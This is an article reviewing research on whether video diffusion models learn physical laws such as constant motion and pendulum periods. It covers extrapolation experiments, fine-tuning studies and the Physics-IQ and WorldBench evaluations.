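| Size and shape | Kept the size and changed the shape |
| Speed and shape | Kept the speed and changed the shape |
| Colour and speed | Kept the colour and changed the speed considerably |
| Colour and size | Kept the colour, with slight changes in size |
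| Size and speed | Mostly kept both, with a slight preference for size at extreme values |

Kang and colleagues use these results to rank the attributes in the order colour, size, velocity, shape. The evidence is strongest for putting colour first and shape last. Speed took priority over shape in all 1,400 tests when the comparison was repeated with the autoencoder of another video generator, CogVideo. Ranking size above velocity rests on a small effect at extreme values. A control experiment supports the idea that conflicts between attributes cause the changes: when all the balls were red, the models predicted speeds and sizes accurately.

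The team suggests that the models preserve whichever attribute would alter the most pixels if it changed. Turning a red square blue changes every pixel of the square, while turning it into a ball changes only the corners. To test this, they replaced the square with a ring, which differs from a ball in many more pixels than a square does. A red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring, so the models did not always preserve colour. The order is therefore better read as a result for these objects than as a fixed ranking, and the pixel explanation remains a hypothesis.

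Colour also predicted shape perfectly in the training clips, so "objects keep their shape" and "red objects are balls" fit those clips equally well. A network that relies on the second rule will turn a red square into a ball without retrieving any particular clip. The experiment shows that the models did not learn that shape persists regardless of colour, but it does not show whether they imitated individual examples or learned a correlation between colour and shape.

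Sethi and colleagues trained models to draw still images of circles at requested radii of 5 to 20 pixels, then asked for radii outside this range. The models from all three training runs succeeded up to 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above. Even where they failed, their circles were closer to the requested size than a copy of the nearest training example would have been, except at a radius of 1 pixel. These models extrapolate a little, so they do more than copy the nearest example.

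### How far the failure extends

Kang and colleagues' models are small compared with current video generators, and apart from the autoencoder they had no training on natural video. The team also fine-tuned one pretrained generator, Stable Video Diffusion, on uniform motion. Its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for the 90-million-parameter model trained from scratch. The fine-tuned model fitted even clips inside the training range poorly, so this is a weak test of whether pretraining helps. Some other pretrained models do extrapolate to new pendulum lengths after fine-tuning. Models trained from scratch can also learn physical regularities. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that two of them learned how a pendulum's restoring force weakens relative to its swing.

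Architecture matters at least as much. *Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulator to train a model called LDR from scratch on speeds of 1 to 4. LDR turns each opening frame into coordinates and calculates their velocity and acceleration by subtraction. A small network predicts only how the acceleration changes, and fixed arithmetic then updates the acceleration, velocity and coordinates in turn. The tests covered speeds from 0.05 to 6 and radii not seen in training.

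| Model of uniform motion | Position error inside the range | Position error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer | 0.081 | 0.705 |
| LDR | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| LDR without the fixed arithmetic | 0.066 | 0.297 |
| LDR with the diffusion model's autoencoder | 0.082 | 0.107 |

All four models were trained on the same clips, so the clips alone cannot explain the diffusion transformer's failure. But LDR's success on uniform motion is little evidence of what a model can learn from training, because its architecture supplies the rule that the diffusion transformer would have had to learn. If LDR's network outputs zero, a ball with no measured acceleration keeps its measured velocity, whatever that velocity is. LDR also did well on bouncing balls and collisions, where its network has to predict abrupt changes in motion, although its errors there rose somewhat more outside the training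 range. Li, Liu and colleagues tested only simple objects and report one run per setting.

The frozen autoencoder may be another cause. Kang and colleagues showed that it preserves the balls' motion, but a model can still find it hard to extrapolate a quantity that the latents preserve. When Sethi and colleagues trained their models directly on pixels, the models got 51.5% of circles with unfamiliar radii right, compared with 7.1% when they used an autoencoder's latents. Part of the difference came from the number of patches the network received, since dividing the latents more finely raised the 7.1% to 36.1%.

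The random seed can also affect how well a model generalises. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models to draw arrows at angles from 45° to 315°, changing only the seed. All ten learned the training angles. On the missing angles, four had average errors below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and the other three failed near 0°, with errors above 30°. Because angles wrap around, this test is closer to filling a gap in the training range than to extrapolating beyond it. Still, models with the same data and architecture can learn different rules, so a single failed run is limited evidence about what an architecture can learn.

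Kang and colleagues' evidence about imitation comes entirely from the generated clips, which may not reflect everything in the model's activations. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that physical plausibility can be decoded from the internal states of video diffusion models even when the generated video breaks physical laws. If a ball speeds up in a generated clip, the network may never have encoded its true speed, or it may have encoded the speed but failed to use it.

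Kang and colleagues' results support the conclusion that training standard video diffusion transformers of this size on a hundred times more clips from the same range of speeds does not make them extrapolate. Sethi and colleagues likewise found no benefit outside the training range when they increased their data from 10,000 to 80,000 images. Kang and colleagues' project page goes too far in concluding that "Video generation fails to learn physical laws from video data, even with scaling," because much depends on the architecture and they tested a narrow range of model sizes. The comparison between 0.012 and 0.427 holds whatever the mechanism, because a single model is enough to show that a model can predict familiar data almost perfectly without having learned constant motion.

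## When fine-tuned video models extend a physical law and when they do not

Kang and colleagues trained nearly all their models from scratch, so their results don't show what a network could do after pretraining on ordinary video. In November 2026, a team at the Harbin Institute of Technology fine-tuned six pretrained image-to-video generators on one kind of motion, a lamp swinging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Their paper, *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tests several abilities separately instead of combining them into a single error figure.

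### A lamp on a shaken support

The lamp and its rod form a rigid pendulum whose support moves sideways. If $\theta$ is the rod's angle from the vertical and $u$ is the support's horizontal position, the motion follows

$$\ddot\theta = -\frac{g\sin\theta + \ddot u\cos\theta}{L_d} - 2\zeta\omega_n\dot\theta, \qquad \omega_n = \sqrt{g/L_d}.$$

Each dot stands for a rate of change, so $\ddot u$ is the support's acceleration. The $\sin\theta$ term is gravity pulling the lamp back, and the $\dot\theta$ term is the damping, here very weak ($\zeta = 0.005$). The equivalent length $L_d$ is the length of a simple pendulum (a point weight on a weightless rod) that would swing with the same period. Given a starting angle and speed, the equation determines the lamp's response to any shaking, so the team could compare every generated video with an exact answer.

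The training set had 5,206 simulated videos, each 12 seconds long, with shaking computed from 91 earthquake records and models of 15 buildings. Each video showed one lamp on a black background, centred in the frame and initially at rest. The lamps had eight shapes and five equivalent lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres.

Each model received the first frame, two numbers for the lamp's length, and the support's motion, given both as a video with the lamp hidden and as a list of positions. The team froze the original weights and trained small additions to them using only the flow-matching loss, which has no physics term. Each model generated two seconds at a time, then used the last two seconds of its output as the history for the next window.

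Before fine-tuning, none of the six models produced a normal lamp swing in any of 60 test cases. Afterwards, the best model, Wan, had an average horizontal error of 18.7 millimetres, less than one pixel, on 400 cases with new earthquakes, buildings, lengths or objects. In another 63 cases, the team halved, changed or stopped the shaking after six seconds. The lamp responded accurately in 60 of these for Wan, between 53 and 63 for four of the other models, and 27 for SANA. No training record resembles these edits, so replaying a training video would not have worked.

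### Resonance, arc and period

A model can have a small average error and still violate the physical law, because most training swings are small, and at small angles the full equation differs little from simpler ones. The team therefore tested three consequences of the equation, which they call tiers. Each tier requires the model to match the equation more closely than the last.

The first tier is resonance. For small angles, $\sin\theta$ is close to $\theta$ and the equation becomes linear. The lamp then follows slow movements of the support, swings widely when the support moves at the lamp's natural frequency, and barely moves when the shaking is much faster. All six models reproduced this pattern, and at resonance their response was within 6% of the correct one.

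The second tier is the arc of the rod. A lamp at distance $D$ from the support rises by $D(1-\cos\theta)$ as it swings to an angle $\theta$ from vertical, or about $D\theta^2/2$ for small angles. No input specifies this rise. Five models kept the lamp close to its arc, but SANA's lamp strayed too far from it at angles of 10° to 30°.

The third tier is the longer period of large swings. Because $\sin\theta$ grows more slowly than $\theta$, gravity pulls a widely swinging lamp back less strongly than the linear equation predicts. Without damping, a swing that reaches a largest angle of $\theta_0$, in radians, has the period

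$$T(\theta_0) = 4\sqrt{\frac{L_d}{g}}\;K\!\left(\sin\frac{\theta_0}{2}\right) \approx 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L_d}{g}}\,\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right),$$

where $K$ is a standard function, the complete elliptic integral of the first kind. A lamp with an equivalent length of one metre takes 2.01 seconds per swing at 10° and 2.15 seconds at 60°, which is 7.1% longer.

To measure this, the team released the lamp from angles of 10° to 60° with the support still, so that only the model's own dynamics could set the period. A model passed if the increase in its period was typically closer to the correct increase than to zero. Given two seconds of a correct swing as history, five models passed at both 45° and 60° with every random seed. Their median increases ranged from 60% to 132% of the correct one, so they reproduced the effect but not its exact size.

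| Model | Mean horizontal error (mm) | Resonance | Arc | Longer period, given 2 s of history | Longer period, from a single frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 18.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In 3 of 4 seeds |
| Hunyuan | 22.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helios | 24.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cosmos | 24.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kandinsky | 25.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SANA | 62.0 | Yes | No | No | No |

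The two-second history covers about one full swing, so the models could have copied the period from it. To check, the team substituted a history that ended in the same frame but came from a linear pendulum, whose period does not depend on amplitude. If the models had been copying, this would have entirely removed the increase in period with amplitude, but the share of the increase that they reproduced fell by only 0.02 to 0.20.

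The models learned the longer period from a weak signal. Within two-second training windows, the nonlinear terms account for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, so ignoring them would have raised the loss very little. Most of that 0.74% comes from the 1.0% of windows in which the lamp swings beyond 45°, or about 300 windows if each video supplies six. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning can teach a law from few examples. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can extend the law to amplitudes it has never seen, because training included some large swings.

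### The law and the state it needs

Given only a single frame of the lamp released from 60°, Hunyuan generated a video in which the lamp hung motionless in mid-air. Given two seconds of video ending in the same pose, it made the lamp swing immediately, with a period that grew with amplitude. Hunyuan could therefore reproduce the law but could not infer the starting state from a single frame.

Solving the pendulum equation requires a starting angle and angular velocity. A history of frames shows both, but a single frame shows only the angle. The model then has to assume that the tilted lamp is at rest, and no training video opens with the lamp in that pose. Each of the six models swung the lamp in at least 78 of 80 releases from small tilts of 10° and 20°. From 45° and 60°, only Wan reproduced the longer period of a large swing. Its period was closer to the correct one than to a linear pendulum's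 in 11 to 18 of 20 releases, depending on the seed, compared with at most 4 for any other model.

A model would also leave the lamp motionless if it had learned that a lamp at rest stays at rest until the support moves, which is true in every training video. This rule and the pendulum law agree for a lamp that hangs straight down, much as keeping and clipping a ball's speed agree within the training range. The rule cannot be the whole explanation, since Hunyuan did make the lamp swing from small tilts. Video generators also have difficulty with single frames in scenes without pendulums. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that these generators, including unadapted versions of Wan, Hunyuan and Cosmos, rarely infer from one frame which of two outcomes will follow.

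A long rollout also has to carry the state from one window to the next through the generated frames alone. Damping shrinks an inherited error by only 2 to 4% per window. Replacing the generated history with correct frames reduced the horizontal error after the first two seconds by 61 to 76%, so most of that error had come from earlier windows. Freezing the correct history at its last frame made the error about ten times larger, which shows that the models use the motion in their history and not only the final pose.

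How often the model starts a new window also affects the damping. Normally it keeps all 48 new frames of a window before starting the next. When the team kept fewer, and so restarted more often, the damping of Wan's swing rose to as much as about twice its usual value, with the same network weights. A user who saw the lamp come to rest too soon might wrongly conclude that the network had learned too much damping.

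Kang and colleagues' velocity error cannot distinguish a misread speed from a wrong law of motion. The Harbin tests are better at this, but both studies test only the models' behaviour. The Harbin team counts a law as learned if the motion obeys it in unseen cases, however the model represents it internally, so their results do not show that any latent represents the lamp's angle or velocity.

### Impacts

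Swinging is smooth, and every cycle gives the model another example of the law. To test other kinds of motion, the team trained one version of Wan on the lamp, a double pendulum and a tall block that rocks on a shaking floor. The model reproduced both resonant frequencies of the double pendulum and the moment when the block lifts off. The block also took longer to rock back when it tilted further, as a real block does.

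However, the model largely missed the block's impacts. When a rocking block hits the floor, it abruptly loses some of its angular speed. In the generated videos, this loss was only 0.31 times the correct value. The autoencoder alone preserved the loss almost perfectly, so compression did not cause the error. A correct history reduced the block's position error by about a fifth, but the loss at impact remained less than half the correct value. The team suggests that impacts may be too brief to learn well, whereas the law governing a swing is visible throughout a video.

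This also shows that a lower trajectory error need not mean a better grasp of the law. The error can also rise while the model still passes all three tiers, as it did when the team removed some of the trained additions. The lamp's error grew 4.5-fold, mostly because the lamp swung as if its rod were 10% shorter.

### How the models find the period

The models could have taken the lamp's natural period from either the numeric lengths or the picture. In training, each shape and rod always came with the same numbers, so both sources fitted the data equally well. The team supplied wrong numbers to find out which source the models used. They then searched for the "fitted length", the length that made the pendulum equation best match the generated motion.

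The wrong numbers had almost no effect on the video models. On one lamp, replacing a short set of numeric lengths with a longer one should have changed the period by 17%, but the period implied by Wan's fitted length changed by a median of 0.31%. When every lamp was given the same length, 1.134 metres, the six models' fitted lengths still correlated with the true ones at 0.90 to 0.99. For an ordinary numerical solution of the pendulum equation, which doesn't use the picture, the error rose from 11.5 millimetres with the right length to between 175 and 214 millimetres with a wrong one.

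The models also handled scenes with two or three objects, although they were trained on scenes with only one. Each object swung at its own period. A model that relied on the numeric input would have swung them all in unison, because that input has room for only one lamp's lengths. Wan also animated a photograph of a real lamp, with fitted lengths of 1.44 to 1.63 metres, compared with 1.41 to 1.57 metres measured from the photograph.

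The main test for case-based generalisation used lamps with equivalent lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, both outside the training range. A model that imitated the most similar training lamp would swing them as if they were 0.81 and 1.51 metres long. All 36 of Wan's fitted lengths fell outside the training range on the correct side. Hunyuan and Helios also did so in every fit, and Cosmos did so in at least 33 of 36. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17% away from the true ones.

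The Harbin team then trained two models from scratch on the same videos, reusing only Wan's autoencoder. One was a small version of Wan and the other a network that directly predicts the next latents. On familiar kinds of cases, both had about half the error of the fine-tuned Wan, and both reproduced the longer period when given a history. But their fitted lengths fell on the correct side of the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 fits. A model that copied the nearest training length, with small errors in both directions, would score about 18, so these results look much like copying. When shown three objects, both models merged them into one object in the centre, the layout of every training video.

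Some of the pretrained models had such habits too. When the team moved the support 750 millimetres from the centre, the motion generated by Wan and Kandinsky followed it, but the other four models shifted the motion back towards the centre by a median of 75 to 288 millimetres. A model can apparently extend a law to a new length and still imitate the training layout.

### How much of this is extrapolation

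The test lengths are new only relative to the fine-tuning set. The generators had already trained on large collections of video, which may well include lamps, swings and other pendulums of many sizes. All six models failed before fine-tuning, so they could not produce the motion on demand, but they may have already learned much of what was needed. Fine-tuning could then have connected that knowledge to a new kind of input, without the models generalising beyond their combined pretraining and fine-tuning data.

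The comparison with models trained from scratch does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the fine-tuned Wan is also larger than the small Wan. The two have the same number of trainable parameters, but the fine-tuned Wan also uses a much larger set of frozen weights. A full-size Wan trained from random initial weights on the lamp videos alone would be a cleaner control, though training it would take a lot of compute.

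The extension is also modest. Because the period grows with the square root of the length, a 1.76-metre lamp has a period only 8% longer than a 1.51-metre one. By contrast, Kang and colleagues' fast balls moved 12 to 50% faster than any in training. A lamp's length is also visible in every frame, while a ball's speed has to be worked out by comparing frames. It is unclear how Wan would have done with a three-metre lamp.

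*PISA Experiments* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of falling objects, shows that pretraining does not guarantee even this much. The team fine-tuned the Open-Sora generator on simulated videos of objects dropping to the ground. About 5,000 videos were enough to make it more accurate than every commercial generator they tested, and a version without pretraining did not match it. The fine-tuning videos placed objects one to three metres from the camera, and the team counted heights of up to 1.5 metres as familiar. When they tested distances of up to five metres and heights of up to 2.5 metres, the average error in the moment of landing roughly doubled, from 0.091 to 0.187 seconds.

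Li, Michel and colleagues conclude that the model may not have learned a general law combining gravity and perspective. Failing to infer the object's state could produce the same errors, because a single image does not show how far away an object is. If two objects appear at the same height in the picture, the more distant one is higher up and takes longer to land. A model that estimated every object to be within three metres would time distant falls wrongly even if it had learned the law of gravity perfectly. The Harbin test of releasing an object after a short history would help distinguish the two explanations.

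### Rare rules and common rules

Some properties that determine motion, such as how bouncy a ball is, don't show in a still image, so a model has to infer them from how things move. In *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a demonstration shows one rule but most of the training data followed another. In their benchmark, TailWorld, a disc hits a movable round pillar, and a three-dimensional version uses a sphere and a cylinder. The rules differ in how bouncy the collision is, the ratio of the two masses, or both, while the objects look the same.

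In each test, a model first sees a demonstration video of a collision under the current rule. It then sees half a second of a new trajectory, before any collision, and must predict the next five seconds. The simulator computes two futures from the same starting point, one under the demonstrated rule and one under a rule that was common in training. Both futures begin with the same half second, so the model can identify the right one only from the demonstration. Every rule and every starting point occurs in training, but never in the tested pairing, so this tests combinatorial generalisation.

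To vary the strength of the habit, the team made the common rule 1, 4 or 16 times as frequent in training as the rare ones. Rare rules always supplied 5% of the training samples, so the models saw the same number of rare examples at every ratio. But raising the ratio from 1 to 16 increased the common rule's share to 80% and cut the share left for all other rules from 90% to 15%, so some of the harm from imbalance could come from less variety.

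The team compared five existing methods for adapting a model to new dynamics, all of which work on object positions extracted from the video. The lowest average position error was 0.18 metres in both the flat and the three-dimensional scenes. In an example with a rare rule, MaNGO, the best method on flat scenes, predicted motion after the collision that was closer to the common rule than to the demonstrated one. This example shows the bias towards common rules directly, whereas average error also includes other mistakes. Cosmos and Wan had errors of 0.44 to 0.69 metres, but the team used them without fine-tuning, so these errors are little evidence of whether the two models are biased towards common rules.

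The proposed remedy, Rule Inference for Transfer (RIFT), represents a rule as a short vector $w$ and predicts the objects' next positions as

$$\hat p_{t+1} = 2p_t - p_{t-1} + b(c_t) + A(c_t)\,w .$$

The first two terms continue the current motion at constant velocity. A network computes the corrections $b$ and $A$ from the recent motion and the scene, which $c_t$ summarises. Because the prediction is linear in $w$, each step of the demonstration gives a linear equation for $w$, and RIFT solves these equations together. It then keeps $w$ fixed while it predicts the new trajectory.

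A short demonstration may not determine all of $w$. RIFT therefore starts from a stored list of rule vectors, one for each training environment, and adjusts each vector to fit the demonstration. The cost $E_e$ of environment $e$ combines the remaining error with the size of the adjustment. RIFT chooses the environment with the smallest value of

$$E_e - \tau\log n_e ,$$

where $n_e$ is the number of times the environment occurred in training and $\tau$ sets how much that number counts. With $\tau = 1$ and a common rule 16 times as frequent as a rare one, the rare rule wins only if its cost is lower by more than $\log 16 \approx 2.8$. With $\tau = 0$, any advantage is enough. A preference for common rules is sensible when the demonstration is ambiguous, for example if the collision is too slight to measure, and it does harm only when it overrides clear evidence.

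RIFT roughly halved the error of the best competing method, to 0.090 metres in flat scenes and 0.099 metres in three dimensions. When the team kept the starting point and changed only the demonstration, RIFT's predictions shifted in the right direction in every valid flat-scene case. Without a demonstration, it did worse than the competing methods, so its advantage comes from the evidence in the video. Xiao and colleagues also report that RIFT had the lowest position errors on recordings of real pendulums. However, RIFT works from positions supplied by a separate network rather than generating video, and its equation already contains the law of constant motion. Its results therefore do not show that a video generator could learn to weigh evidence in this way.

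Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhysiCalWorld*, apply a similar idea to models that predict latents. Their method compresses a clip of exploratory actions into one vector, which the model then uses in all its predictions for that scene. They tested it on a simulated robot arm whose joints have different amounts of damping. Within the training range, a comparison model that received the true damping values as numbers was more accurate than the clip-based model. Outside that range, the comparison model's predictions deteriorated sharply, while the clip-based model's deteriorated much less. A damping value outside the training range is an unfamiliar input, like the initial states that Kang and colleagues supplied as numbers, but a clip of a heavily damped arm may still resemble clips the model has seen.

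### Building motion into the model

In August 2026 Li, Liu and colleagues presented their latent dynamics reasoning model, LDR, as the first video world model to extrapolate learned dynamics beyond its training distribution. Where RIFT builds in constant velocity, LDR builds in constant acceleration. Written out for coordinates $z_t$ with velocity $\dot z$ and acceleration $\ddot z$, its fixed arithmetic is

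$$\ddot z_{t-2} = \ddot z_{t-3} + f_\theta(\dot z_{t-3}, z_{t-3}), \qquad \dot z_{t-1} = \dot z_{t-2} + \ddot z_{t-2}, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \dot z_{t-1}.$$

The dynamics network $f_\theta$ supplies only the change in acceleration. A decoder draws each new frame by shifting and stretching the pixels of the last of the opening frames.

The team compared LDR with a diffusion transformer trained on the same clips, using five kinds of motion. LDR extrapolated uniform motion almost perfectly, and the table gives the position errors for the other four.

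| Motion | Diffusion transformer, inside / outside the range | LDR, inside / outside the range | Correct change in acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall under gravity | 0.076 / 0.459 | 0.031 / 0.040 | Always zero |
| Ball that moves while growing or shrinking | 0.067 / 0.246 | 0.040 / 0.046 | Always zero |
| Bouncing ball | 0.064 / 0.243 | 0.057 / 0.075 | Abrupt at each bounce |
| Collision of two balls | 0.057 / 0.191 | 0.051 / 0.078 | Abrupt at impact |

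Averaged over all five tasks, error outside the training range increased 23.9 times less for LDR than for the diffusion transformer, but this factor varied widely between tasks. Acceleration never changes in uniform motion, free fall or the task where a ball grows or shrinks, so a dynamics network that always outputs zero is already correct. On those three tasks, LDR's increase in error was about 66 times smaller. On bounces and collisions, where $f_\theta$ has to learn something, it was about 7 times smaller. The factor of 7 is still a substantial improvement, and it better measures how well LDR extrapolates *learned* dynamics.

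When one model had to learn all five motions, the advantage was 27.7-fold at 256 by 256 pixels but only 5.1-fold at 128 by 128, largely because the diffusion transformer extrapolated much worse at the higher resolution. A version of LDR without the fixed arithmetic, when trained on all five motions together, mixed them up even inside the training range. For instance, it pulled a ball downwards when the ball should have moved in a straight line.

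LDR also handled unfamiliar appearances. After training on red balls that moved to the right, it correctly moved a blue square to the left, whereas Kang and colleagues' models turned red squares into balls. This is largely because LDR's decoder moves the pixels it receives instead of redrawing the object. For the same reason, LDR may be unable to predict changes in appearance, such as a gradual change of colour.

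Whether LDR was the first depends on the definition. Li, Liu and colleagues limit their evidence to simulated scenes with simple objects, where earlier work had already tested extrapolation. *Render, Don't Decode* (May 2026) presented a model that continued clips from Kang and colleagues' simulator with ball sizes and speeds outside the model's training range. *Unlocking Temporal Generalization in Hamiltonian Video Dynamics Models* (July 2026) examined predictions with larger time steps than those in training. LDR's more distinctive contribution is a quantitative comparison across five tasks.

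Li, Liu and colleagues also argue that a model extrapolates dynamics only if its architecture has the reasoning built in. The Harbin results count against a strict version of that claim, because Wan has no built-in equation of motion, yet it gave lamps outside the fine-tuning range roughly the right period. The claim may still hold for models trained from scratch on a narrow set of clips, because nothing in their architecture or earlier training favours the correct law over the many other rules that fit the clips.

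## Testing large pretrained video models whose training data are unknown

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a test scene is new to Sora, Veo or most other large video generators, so passing a behavioural test usually reveals less than failing one. A model that correctly draws a cup falling off a table may have learned how objects fall, or it may only be reproducing familiar footage. If it gets the cup wrong, that is evidence that it has not learned the rule, unless the failure has another cause, such as a vague prompt, an unlucky sample or an opening frame that does not determine what happens next. Researchers have tried four kinds of test, which differ mainly in how well they exclude such causes.

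### Comparing a generated clip with a recording

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, which consists of film of 66 real experiments. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. The team chose unusual arrangements like this so that a model could not succeed by reproducing a common pattern. They filmed each experiment twice with three cameras, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that segment, usually with a text description, and generates the remaining five seconds.

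To score the result, a program marks every pixel that changes between frames as moving. It then compares the moving regions of the real and generated clips, $M_{\text{real}}$ and $M_{\text{gen}}$, by their intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so two 100-pixel regions that share 50 pixels have an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33. Motamed and colleagues compute it for where anything moved, where and when it moved, and where and how much it moved. They also measure the squared difference between pixel values. Two real takes of the same experiment have an average IoU of 0.68 for place and 0.54 for place and time, because small differences in friction or release change the outcome. To calculate the score, they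 therefore divide each IoU by the value for two real takes, average the three results and subtract a penalty for pixel error, so that a second real take would score 100.

In January 2025, the highest physics score among eight model versions was 29.5, achieved by a version of Google's VideoPoet that takes several frames as input. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its clips looked the most real. When the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro tried to pick the generated clip out of a pair, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and up to 86.9% of the time for the other models. Across the eight versions, the correlation between realism and physics score was −0.46, which is not statistically significant.

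Motamed and colleagues conclude that realism does not imply physical understanding, and Sora alone is enough to support that, since its videos look realistic but score low on physics. The correlation between realism and physics scores is weak evidence, because with eight models its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.36. Sora's low score is partly unrelated to physics, because the model often cut to another shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, which ruins the overlap with footage from a fixed camera.

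Later scores confirm how much such details matter. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the 198 recordings that serve as test cases. They found unclear or wrong prompts for 69 of them, and motion unrelated to the experiment in 59. They rewrote the prompts to suit each model, removed the stray motion and changed the score. The original score adds up the overlaps before dividing, which gives more weight to experiments whose two takes agree closely. The new one scores each video $n$ separately:

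$$s_n = \frac14\left[\min\!\left(1, \frac{r_n^{\text{MSE}}}{v_n^{\text{MSE}}}\right) + \sum_{\text{3 IoUs}} \min\!\left(1, \frac{v_n}{r_n}\right)\right],$$

where $v_n$ compares the generated clip with the first real take and $r_n$ compares the second take with the first. The table gives averages over four runs, each starting from a single frame.

| Model | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
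| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

No model comes near 100 on either version, so the overall conclusion from 2025 still holds for generators that start from one frame. The ranking is much less certain. Better prompts alone doubled Sora 2's original score, to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera motion. A single run in October 2025, soon after Sora 2's release, had scored 42.8 with the original prompts, but a run in December scored 13.5. When a model runs on a company's servers, outsiders may not know which version of it they are testing, let alone what data it was trained on.

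### Choosing among samples

A video generator produces a different clip each time it starts from new noise, so one bad clip does not show that the model cannot produce a good one. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, generated 16 clips for each test case and used V-JEPA 2 to choose between them. V-JEPA 2 takes in the first frames of a short window and predicts the latents $\hat z_k$ of the frames that follow. A program compares these with the latents $z_k$ that V-JEPA 2 computes once it has the whole window, then averages the mismatch over all windows $k$ in the clip:

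$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(1 - \cos(\hat z_k, z_k)\big).$$

The method keeps the clip with the lowest $S$, the one whose continuation V-JEPA 2 predicts best. The table shows Physics-IQ scores for generation from one frame. For comparison, the last column gives the scores with Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts video, as the judge.

| Generator | Ordinary sampling | Best of 16, V-JEPA 2 | Best of 16, Qwen3-VL |
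|---|---|---|---|
| vLDM | 27.8 | 32.9 | 28.5 |
| MAGI-1 | 29.8 | 36.6 | 30.2 |
| Wan 2.2 | 38.3 | 44.4 | 38.5 |
| Sora 2 | 42.3 | 46.4 | 42.5 |

The team also used $S$ to steer the removal of noise as the model generated a clip. With three seconds of video as input, this combination won a Physics-IQ competition at a 2025 conference. It scored 62.64%, 7.42 points above the previous best.

The generators can produce better clips than they usually do, so part of their failure on Physics-IQ comes from sampling. But selecting better clips adds only four to seven points and requires a second network to identify them. Most of the gap between 62.64 and the scores in the table comes from the input. Without this selection, MAGI-1 scored about 55 when given three seconds of video and 30 when given one frame. The Harbin team's models also did better with a short history.

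V-JEPA 2 may also score steady, smooth clips higher, and these overlap better with fixed-camera footage even if their physics is no better. But human raters preferred the selected clips, with a win rate 11.4% higher than the baseline's, so the benefit is not only an artefact of the overlap score.

### Measuring one constant at a time

A model with a low overlap score may have used the wrong gravity, got a distance wrong or let the background drift, and the score does not show which. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses tests that each target a single concept or physical constant. For concepts such as object permanence, it compares the outlines of objects in the generated clip with the true outlines. For constants, it tracks an object in the generated clip, converts its path to metres and fits a curve.

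In a drop, the curvature of the path gives the acceleration, which should be 9.81 m/s². When a block slides down a ramp of angle $\theta$ with acceleration $a$, the friction coefficient is

$$\mu = \frac{g\sin\theta - a}{g\cos\theta},$$

so a block that accelerates at 2 m/s² on a 30° ramp implies $\mu \approx 0.34$. When a steel ball of radius $r$ and density $\rho_s$ sinks through a liquid of density $\rho_f$ at a steady speed $v_t$, the viscosity is

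$$\eta = \frac{2r^2(\rho_s - \rho_f)g}{9v_t}.$$

The method gave a gravity of 9.78 ± 0.38 m/s² on real footage of falling objects, so the measurement itself adds little error. The next table shows the gravity measured in the models' continuations of simulated clips.

| Model | Input | Dropped object (m/s²) | Thrown object (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-2.5 | Video | 10.5 ± 3.9 | 12.5 ± 3.3 |
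| Cosmos-1, autoregressive | Video | 10.8 ± 2.9 | 7.4 ± 1.2 |
| Kling 3.0 | Image | 5.8 ± 2.6 | 4.6 ± 3.7 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | Image | 1.2 ± 1.2 | 3.1 ± 2.6 |
| Wan 2.2 | Image | 1.2 ± 2.6 | 0.1 ± 1.0 |
| CogVideoX | Image | −0.2 ± 2.4 | 0.3 ± 1.6 |

In simulated clips of dropped objects, Cosmos-2.5 comes close to the right average for gravity, but its values vary widely from clip to clip. When it continued real footage of drops, its average was only 4.8 m/s². The smaller Cosmos-2 model showed the opposite pattern, averaging 4.3 m/s² on simulated clips and 8.9 m/s² on real ones. A model that had learned gravity as a constant would apply the same value to both. Upadhyay and colleagues say that models do about equally well on real and simulated scenes, which may be true of overall quality but not of these gravity estimates.

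The very low accelerations from image-based models are harder to interpret. One frame of an object in mid-air does not show whether it is already falling, or how fast time should run in the clip. If a generator renders a perfect fall at half speed, the measured acceleration is a quarter of the true one, about 2.5 m/s². The generated objects usually followed paths of the right shape, straight down or along a parabola, but at the wrong rate. This would be consistent with a model that has learned the form of the motion but not its scale. That failure is milder than having learned no law at all, but it is still serious in a model meant to replace a physics simulator.

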